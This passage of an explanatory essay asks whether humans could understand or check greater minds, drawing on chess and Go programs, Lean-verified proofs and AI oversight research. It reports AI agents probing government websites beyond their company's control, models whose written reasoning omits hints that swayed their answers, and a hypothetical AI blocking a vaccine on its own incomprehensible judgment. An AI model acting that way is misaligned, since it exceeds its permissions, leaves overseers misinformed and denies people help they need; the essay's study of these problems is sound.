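A forecaster doesn't always need to model a mind's choices, because some actions are impossible for any mind. Nielsen gave examples from physics and computer science. Under special relativity, a faster-than-light signal could also carry a message into the past, so very likely no technology will ever send such a signal. In 1982, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future machines without being able to describe the machines.

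Even a greater mind could not predict some things. In the game of pinball that AI Impacts analyses, any error in the ball's estimated position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times (5¹²), to the size of a disk, so nobody can predict the path any further. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces, and no instrument can locate a pinball to within less than an atom's width anyway. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes the general argument that such errors make extra intelligence less and less useful past some point. A greater mind might still achieve its aim without predicting the path, by controlling the ball or by choosing a plan that works wherever it lands, just as an engineer can build a sea wall without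 predicting each wave.

Scarcity would also constrain greater minds. The philosopher Max More objected to Vinge that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments, raise money and obtain the cooperation of slower people and institutions. Even if it could do without human help, it would have finite energy and matter, and using them for one purpose would leave less for another. Bostrom expected that if several greater minds competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge, by contrast, had suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations become too strange to interact with.

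Nielsen observed that a prediction can be useful without being certain, as long as it doesn't give every outcome the same probability. By that standard, unenhanced people could still make useful predictions about a world run by greater minds. Those predictions would be much less informative, though, because physical and economic limits rule out some futures without determining which of the others will happen. Ancient Rome and modern Tokyo, for example, are very different cities despite being subject to the same laws of physics and the same need to economize.

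Bostrom also objected to Vinge's strongest wording, because calling the future unknowable means that nobody could learn anything about it, which is a much bolder claim than saying that nobody knows much yet. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, complains that people already treat events a few decades away as "not just unknown, but unknowable". Calling the future unknowable can thus discourage people from finding out what they could know about it.

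### Whether some ideas are closed to human minds

People might fail to understand a greater mind because no human brain can form its ideas, or because nobody has time to learn them. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch rejects the first possibility. He argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Someone with enough time and paper can carry out any computation, and Deutsch regards thinking as a kind of computation. On this view, greater minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase by using computers. To Deutsch, believing that some parts of nature must always be beyond human reason is little different from believing in the supernatural.

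Hanson had used a related argument against Vinge's comparison with animals. In a 2008 interview, later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. But goldfish seem to lack abstract thought altogether, rather than just having less of it than we do. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between systems that can express almost anything and systems that can express very little, and Hanson placed humans in the first group. If he is right, a greater mind would be more capable than ours but still in the same group, so the goldfish would be a poor guide to whether we could understand such a mind.

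The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In 1989 he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys are closed to the theory of the electron, and he saw no reason why humans should be the first animals without such limits. His main example is consciousness, which he thinks is explained by some natural property of the brain, not by anything supernatural, as Deutsch's objection would suggest. He argues that we observe only experiences through introspection and only brain tissue through the senses, so we can't form the concept that would link them, though a different kind of mind might find the explanation easy.

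The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing problems, which humans can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Rats can learn many mazes, but apparently not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they have no concept of a prime. Chomsky argues that the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language quickly must also restrict what she can learn. A mind with no built-in tendencies would learn nothing, and any set of tendencies suits it to some ideas and not to others.

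Deutsch's argument assumes that anyone who can carry out a computation can also come to understand it. But if someone spent centuries working through a simulation of Einstein's brain with pencil and paper, the simulation might understand relativity while the person understood only the arithmetic. Deutsch could reply that the person could then study what the simulated Einstein wrote, as physics students do. Students can learn from Einstein, however, because human brains can acquire his concepts, and McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether human brains could also acquire the concepts of a greater mind.

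The record of science can't settle the matter either. Past successes show only that people could understand those particular ideas, and an idea beyond them would look like an ordinary unsolved problem, if they noticed it at all. McGinn's example may also turn out to be a solvable problem. Many biologists once believed that living things needed a special vital force, until chemistry explained most of what the force was supposed to do.

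### The limits of a working life

Time is a barrier to understanding whether or not some ideas are closed to unenhanced people. One reader of *Vinge's Principle* asked whether people could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. They could in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one per second without sleeping would take more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over 1,100 years to reproduce the search for a three-minute move.

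Reading sets a similar limit. A person who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, gets through 28.8 million words a year, or about 1.15 billion in a 40-year working life. Nobody reading at that rate could finish a longer chain of reasoning, even if a child could follow every step and the reader never forgot or reread anything. A machine that produced 100 words of reasoning a second would reach that length in 133 days, and in a year it would produce enough to fill nearly three working lives of reading.

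Good explanations can make ideas quicker to learn. Students now learn in a few months the calculus that Newton and Leibniz spent years developing, because later mathematicians found better notation and simpler proofs. A greater mind might be an excellent teacher and find short explanations for most of what it knew. But some arguments may have no short version. The logician Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of logic can make some proofs enormously shorter, so people who keep to the weaker system need the longer proofs. They could adopt the stronger system, but would first need a reason to trust it.

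People could also divide the work. A thousand readers could finish 1.15 billion words in ten working days. Hanson argued that limits on what one person can handle don't apply to humanity as a whole, since groups already manage systems that none of their members fully understands. Finney and colleagues include an example from Damien Sullivan, who had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. An airline passenger is still safe because every part of the aircraft has someone who understands it and someone else who has checked it.

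Like Ashby's method of solving a problem one component at a time, dividing a design among a thousand readers works when the parts are largely independent. If the readers have to check how each section fits with every other, they have 499,500 pairs to consider. Aircraft engineers keep that number down by designing parts that interact in few ways. A greater mind that could keep the whole design in view would have less reason to limit interactions unless people asked it to, and a design with fewer interactions might not work as well.

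Lack of time therefore remains a barrier even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand everything. If understanding a decision takes 300 years of study, the people living with it are in much the same position as if they could never understand it.

### A horizon that depends on the observer

In 1982, Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference, and Hans Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said the change would be smooth and intelligible to anyone taking part in it. Orban quotes Vinge's recollection that Moravec added, "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge granted that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became more intelligent along the way.

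Vinge made the same concession in notes for a 2010 talk, where he explained why many enthusiasts found intelligence amplification comforting. For someone who was becoming smarter and smarter, he wrote, the Singularity "might be as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions". Mike Lorrey had gone further in 1998, arguing that the Singularity is a horizon that recedes as the observer advances, so nobody ever reaches it. Some people alive then would already have found the civilization of the internet incomprehensible, he said, while the people building it thought of themselves as ordinary.

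How much of the future can be known depends on the intelligence of the person trying to predict it. An enhanced person might easily make forecasts that an unenhanced person couldn't. People with intermediate abilities might explain the greatest minds to everyone else, but each explanation would lose something. If each level of ability could pass on 80% of what it understood to the level below, about a third of the original would remain after five steps and about a tenth after ten. Unenhanced people might then know which decisions had been made but understand far too little to judge whether they were wise.

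Vinge agreed in 1998 that "horizon" was the better word for someone who became greater than human, but he had two reservations. First, earlier technological changes had stayed within the natural flexibility of the human mind, whereas this one might be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, a person might gradually develop into a mind that understood everything, yet not survive the change as the same person. A child develops continuously from a fertilized egg, but nobody would say that the egg had come to understand the world. Vinge had told Kelly that a mind a million or a billion times greater than its original would resemble it about as much as an adult resembles the egg.

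An enhanced person would also have to keep up as machines improve. A person whose parents selected her genes gets only one improvement, before she is born. If machines overtake her when she is 30, she will face the same limit on what she can understand as everyone else, only somewhat later. Keeping pace would probably require brain emulation or some other enhancement that adults could have repeatedly.

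### Interpreting the science of enhanced humans

Human enhancement could leave unenhanced people unable to follow new science, even without superhuman machines. Chiang's (2000) *Catching crumbs from the table*, a short story in *Nature*, is written as an editorial from a future scientific journal. A gene therapy given to embryos has produced "metahumans", who exchange their findings through digital neural transfer, a direct link between brains and machines. No human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. The journal used to print metahuman results translated into human language, but even the most brilliant human readers found the translations puzzling.

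Some of the human scientists have given up, and the rest try to interpret the metahumans' work. They try to decipher papers, take apart devices to learn the principles behind them, and observe laboratories from a distance. For example, they study a giant collider under the Gobi Desert with a portable neutrino detector that they don't understand either. Their best result is an interpretation of some ten-year-old papers on genetics, which experiments have confirmed. They have therefore understood and verified old work in one narrow subject, but they can't predict what the metahumans will discover next.

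Chiang's story is fiction, so it can't show that enhancement would produce such a gap, but it does describe the conditions that would be needed. His metahumans are very clever, but they also communicate in a way that nobody else can use, and the therapy has to start before the embryo's brain begins to form, so no adult can join them. A gain of 50 IQ points wouldn't create either barrier. Most people who gained that much would still be within the present human range, where even the most able people publish in ordinary language that others can learn to read. The first generation of strongly enhanced people would probably be no harder to follow than today's best specialists, unless they also developed a private means of communication.

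For Chiang, the gap between humans and metahumans does the most harm within families. Parents of a metahuman child can either let her use neural transfer, which will make her incomprehensible to them, or keep her from it and deprive her of the only company in which she could develop normally. By the time of the editorial, almost no parents still choose the therapy that makes a child metahuman. Science remains beyond human reach, however, because existing metahumans are still doing it.

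## What people have been able to follow of superior reasoning so far

Chiang's human scientists are fictional, but chess and Go players have spent years studying programs far stronger than they are. Players can copy the programs' moves, which are clearly good, and researchers have tried to find out whether players can also understand the ideas behind them.

### Teaching a program's ideas to grandmasters

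AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers between lines of play that AlphaZero preferred and lines it rejected, and looked for the simplest pattern that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, then discarded those that human games could account for and those that didn't help a second AI that hadn't already learned them.

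The grandmasters first tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Together, their percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before they saw the calculations and 24 out of 52 afterwards.

The study had no comparison group that took the second test without the lesson, so part of the gain could have come from easier puzzles or practice. Because a correct answer meant only that the grandmaster had chosen AlphaZero's move, the players' comments are better evidence of understanding. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could drive it away. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square it would retreat to, which seems to save time. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster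 explained that the pawn's advance would give White a target to attack. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. Their results support this only for the concepts they kept after removing any they couldn't teach to another machine. Their pupils were also exceptional players. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, a level that only a few dozen living players reach.

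### Go professionals after AlphaGo

The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and strong Go programs later became available to everyone. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. To judge the moves, they used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns, then compared the chance of winning after the human's choice with the chance after the program's.

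The quality of professional Go players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years, then began to improve after 2016–2017, according to Scientific American. Players also introduced new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones, but afterwards they became associated with better decisions.

This is evidence that people learned something from the programs, but not that they understood what they learned. A program graded the moves, so a professional who memorized a program's openings would have scored higher even without knowing why they worked. The copied moves would also have counted as new if no human had played them before. A second study has the same weakness. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes an analysis of nearly 750,000 moves that found professionals made better decisions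 when they used strategies a program had suggested.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians usually have to understand a proof before they can check it, but computers have changed this. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes far too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use a program such as Lean.

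An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Lean can verify a proof even if nobody understands why it takes the steps it does.

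On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

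Lean code accompanied 290 of the results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) lists the checks that people still have to make. The first is whether the code states the same theorem as the paper. In about 38 of the 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He writes it as two lines of Lean that look right but allow the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false and nobody could prove it, though Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement. It would be more dangerous to start from an assumption that no numbers can meet, because the statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it that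 establishes nothing of interest.

An expert can find an error in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, the meaning of the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the list's irregular cases. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

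Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen describe another gap, between a written proof and its Lean version, in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026). An AI system may change its English argument while translating it into Lean. They claim this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The theorem could still be true, because Lean's kernel checked the Lean proof. But a mathematician who reads the English paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

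Some of the October papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The difficulty may come from poor writing rather than the limits of the reader's mind. Mathematicians seem to have followed at least one earlier result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, released in May, has already inspired further work.

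### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which are formally proven never to accept a false theorem. The volunteers also confirmed that Alpöge had used exactly the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This addresses Buzzard's first question far better than most of the October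 papers do.

Understanding has come more slowly. Alpöge, the proof's co-author, wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Much like Chiang's scientists, he could therefore verify the result but only partly explain it.

A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 12 years to read 17 million lines. But the length of the code is a poor guide to how difficult the ideas are. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude had earlier turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, and specialists have understood Andrew Wiles's 129-page original since the 1990s. One team has already compressed the new proof to about 76,000 lines,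 according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. At the same speed, a person could read that version in about 13 working days, though reading it would not necessarily mean understanding it.

Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, so they gain little from learning that it is true. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. Checkers confirmed the result in a day, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has released a draft explanation of the methods, but nobody yet knows how long people will need to learn any new mathematics it contains.

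### When nobody can tell depth from error

The dispute over the abc conjecture shows what can happen when experts have neither an explanation they can follow nor a mechanical check. The conjecture is, roughly, that if whole numbers a, b and c share no common factor and a + b = c, then c is only rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is 30.

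In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, announced a proof of the abc conjecture that used a large theory he had developed himself. A 2017 blog post, *Latest on abc*, explains why others found it so hard to check. Readers had to work through nearly 500 pages to reach a crucial theorem, whose proof was essentially a statement that everything followed immediately from the definitions. A few people close to Mochizuki claimed to understand the proof but had little success in explaining it to anyone else.

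In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that one step of Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture doesn't work. In 2020, a journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki announced that it would publish the proof anyway. A later post, *Latest on abc*, reports Scholze saying that his judgement had not changed. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most experts still consider the conjecture open. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto who finds parts of the theory useful, is organizing an international research year for 2027–2028 to get specialists talking again.

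For years, most mathematicians couldn't tell whether Mochizuki was far ahead of them or wrong. Unenhanced people could face the same uncertainty if an enhanced scientist told them a proof was correct but too advanced for them. A complete Lean proof could settle whether the theorem is true without anyone having to understand the theory. If nobody could put the claim into Lean, unenhanced people would have to find the doubtful step themselves, as Scholze and Stix tried to do, or decide whom to trust.

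### Reading a machine's own account

A machine could also output an explanation of its reasoning. OpenAI's October release included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Such summaries help people understand a result only if they describe the reasoning that produced it.

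In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The test still shows how a clear and plausible explanation can leave out the real reason for an answer, so a reader could follow every sentence and still be mistaken about why the model gave it.

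When two machines argue against each other, one might point out what the other omits. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), pairs of AI models defended opposite answers to questions about a story. The human judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

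But those judges lacked only information, since anyone who had read the story could have answered the questions. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to the problem of superior minds in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where weaker AI models judged stronger ones. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Those tasks are more like the position of unenhanced people, who might have all the facts and still be unable to decide which argument is better.

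### Leaders who are much more intelligent than their followers

People already vary enough in intelligence for researchers to study how groups respond to leaders who are more able than they are. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can influence less intelligent people only if they can follow what the leader says. He put the limit at a gap of about one standard deviation. Leaders also lose influence if more intelligent members of the group can criticize them. If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below that level, then:

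influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

The first bracket is the share of people less intelligent than the leader but close enough to follow, and the second is the share who are more intelligent. The result is highest when *z* equals ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, so the ideal leader is about 18 IQ points above the group's average.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this prediction on 379 middle managers, mostly at multinational companies. An average of about eight subordinates, colleagues and superiors rated each manager's leadership. Intelligence scores were available for 171 of the managers. The researchers expected the ratings to peak at an IQ of about 124, and the actual peak was about 120. Ratings clearly rose with intelligence around an IQ of 106 but were falling by about 128.

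The sample contained few people in the range where ratings fell. If scores followed a bell curve with the sample's average and spread, only about ten of the 171 managers would have had an IQ above 128, and probably none would have reached 150. The study also measured what people thought of their leaders, not whether people understood them or whether the leaders made good decisions. According to Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders*, earlier research found that groups with more intelligent leaders do better by objective measures. A group might therefore rate its best leader poorly.

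Antonakis and colleagues mention a similar pattern among American presidents. The more brilliant ones seem to have performed better in office but won their elections by narrower margins. They also quote a researcher who concluded in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

Under Simonton's formula, less than 1% of a group's members could understand a leader whose IQ is 50 points above the group's average. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and the formula assumes that leaders don't simplify their message. An enhanced leader could simplify it, but followers would then be judging the simplified version.

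### How much of this applies to enhanced people

Strongly enhanced people would in one respect be easier to learn from than AlphaZero, because they could answer questions and notice what a student had misunderstood. The grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves and calculations to study. The chess study is weaker evidence about minds far outside the present human range, because nobody knows how many of AlphaZero's ideas were too hard to teach.

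Chess and mathematics also have clear tests of success. A grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's move can play out the position against a strong program, and a mathematician who doubts a theorem can run the Lean code. A pension reform has no such test, because people have to live with it before they can judge it, and even then they never see what would have happened without it.

Claims about values are even harder to check, because a checker can only compare a proof with a statement that people have already agreed on. A computer could confirm that a tax plan would raise a certain sum under stated assumptions, but whether the burden is fair depends on what people mean by fairness. Axiom needed thousands of lines to define objects whose meaning mathematicians don't dispute, whereas people have no agreed definition of a good society.

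Unenhanced people could therefore disagree with far more intelligent people about aims without being mistaken. But such a disagreement can be hard to distinguish from a failure to understand the consequences. Enhanced officials could say that critics of a policy would support it if they understood it, and the critics might have no way to check.

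## How to plan for a world the planners may not understand

People do not yet have to trust officials far more intelligent than themselves, so they can still influence how greater minds come about. Vinge believed no government could prevent the Singularity, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. But humans start the process, and he thought this gave them "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared the process to an avalanche that a small push can set off, and admitted that the right push might not be obvious.

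Writers have since proposed at least four ways to use that freedom. People could stop AI and make researchers more intelligent first, leave the hardest decisions to wiser successors, put off anything they can't undo, or settle certain matters before superhuman minds exist. The proposals overlap, but they differ in what they assume people today can get right.

### Stopping AI while people become more intelligent

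Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop developing the most capable AI systems and to invest in human enhancement during the halt. Enhanced researchers would then have years or decades to solve the alignment problem before anyone built a superhuman machine. People today would only have to recognize that they can't solve the problem themselves, and wouldn't have to understand the eventual solution.

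Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the problem. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI would have to be dangerously intelligent to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't. They add that nobody would know how to check its proposal.

Yudkowsky and Soares insist that enhancement can't succeed as a plan while an AI race continues. Making humans smarter than Einstein, they write, is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". Even if today's AI helped doctors produce enhanced adults quickly, those adults probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence while competitors rushed to build an unsafe one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask people who dislike enhancement to support a halt to the race anyway, and to argue later about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidize it. They are far from certain that enhancement would work,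 and they want humanity to pursue several other plans that don't rely on AI.

The more dangerous AI is, the more drastic a halt is worth imposing. *The Problem*, from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at one in ten over the next hundred years. A halt would be worth decades of lost medical and economic progress if MIRI is right. It might still be worth it if Ord is right, but its supporters would have to show that it would remove most of the risk and not just postpone it.

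The best objection to this plan is that unenhanced people have to do the hardest political work before any enhanced people can help them. The halt would have to cover every country that could build frontier AI, and it would have to last. If an agreement had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 40% chance of lasting 45 years. Secret projects would also become easier each year as computing got cheaper.

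Some money for enhancement is already available without a halt. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, announced a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" in 2026. It planned to give $2–4 million to technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations, which Benson-Tilsen is helping to make, by the end of November. The final sum could exceed the estimate, as it often has before. The fund's main round in 2024 gave out $19.86 million after an estimate of $5–15 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

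The fund gives a different reason for enhancement than Yudkowsky and Soares do. It hopes that more intelligent humans could "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically", which they would only need to do if AI kept advancing. Tallinn also pays for efforts to restrain AI. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) lists speed limits on training runs and global off switches among the projects Tallinn wants to support. Shapira, who helps recommend grants in another of the fund's rounds, adds that Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Growth in Anthropic's value may therefore help pay for attempts to slow AI down.

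### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

Enhanced researchers would be one kind of successor. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed another, a superhuman AI that would work out what humanity would want if it were wiser, and act on that.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would apply the same reasoning to everybody, estimating what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. In judging agreement, it might give more weight to a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity than to a mild, confused preference of 60%.

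With this method, planners choose a procedure and let it determine the values of the far future. The procedure could replace itself if people's wiser selves wanted that. But planners can check its answers only in easy cases, such as when Fred can open box B and find the diamond. Yudkowsky also describes "long distance" volitions, which the present person would find "blankly incomprehensible". If the AI reported one of these, Fred could not tell a profound discovery from a software error.

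Yudkowsky's answer was that an AI should act on a warning more readily than on an instruction. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for a reason nobody today could grasp, that might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying all of it. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to work out, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

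This limits the damage from a mistaken instruction, but a mistaken warning can also do harm. If the AI blocked a vaccine for a reason people couldn't understand, patients would die, and nobody could tell whether blocking it had prevented something worse.

There may also be no single answer for the AI to find. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a very large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. If the hunter-gatherer spent years studying science, he might come to share the scientist's curiosity, but he might have become someone else rather than discovered what he had wanted all along. Yudkowsky accepted that different courses of events would produce different educated versions of the same person, who would probably build different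 AIs. He wanted the procedure to leave options open wherever the future versions of humanity disagreed, which could leave the most important questions largely unanswered.

Yudkowsky set a stricter rule for humans, who should not act on guesses about what a friend would want beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He thought people guess badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition while that person protested. Enhanced officials would be better at guessing, but they might be just as eager to interfere. Under this rule, they could not overrule their critics on the grounds that the critics would agree if they were more intelligent.

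Volition also can't replace alignment research. Yudkowsky compared arguing about which aim to give an AI to planning the victory party before winning the revolution, because researchers must first learn how to make an AI reliably pursue a chosen aim.

### Keeping options open

A planner who can't tell which future is best could try to avoid ruling out any good ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters, which he puts at one in six over the next century. Once reasonably safe, people would begin a "Long Reflection" to work out what kind of future they want before acting on a grand scale.

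EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists estimates of how long such a reflection would take, from thousands of years to perhaps a million. It also includes a description by the philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues in which people might reflect with improved cognitive ability. Enhancement could well help, but it would also settle in advance one of the main questions for reflection, whether humans should remain as they are.

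In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, or use it to discover the best future. Sustaining it looks especially hard. If the reflection had a one in 100,000 chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years but about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million. Any group that stopped reflecting and began to settle space would also gain an advantage over the groups that waited.

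Slowing AI is a much more modest way to keep options open. Dario Amodei called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

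By early October, recent company and government measures had not produced a binding limit on the pace of AI development. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, and would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. An earlier pause in the summer lasted only two weeks, and both were decisions by one company that had lost control of some of its own agents. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks.

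Greaves's article *Cluelessness* (2016) explains why keeping options open may require as much foresight as the other strategies. She distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's effects. The first is simple cluelessness. A driver who stops for a pedestrian slightly delays the cars behind, which changes when people meet and which children they have, and one of those children might become a tyrant. The driver can ignore this, because driving on is just as likely to produce a tyrant. In complex cluelessness, people have reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and don't know how to weigh those reasons. Her examples include charities that save lives, which may also change the size of the population for better or worse.

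A slowdown in AI development is a case of complex cluelessness. It would give alignment researchers more time, but it might also let a less careful country take the lead, and people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Delay can also remove options, since a country that could negotiate from strength in 2027 may have nothing to offer in 2035. Human enhancement raises the same difficulty because it could speed up both AGI development and the work of making AGI safe. Doing nothing would also have large and uncertain effects.

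### Settling some matters in advance

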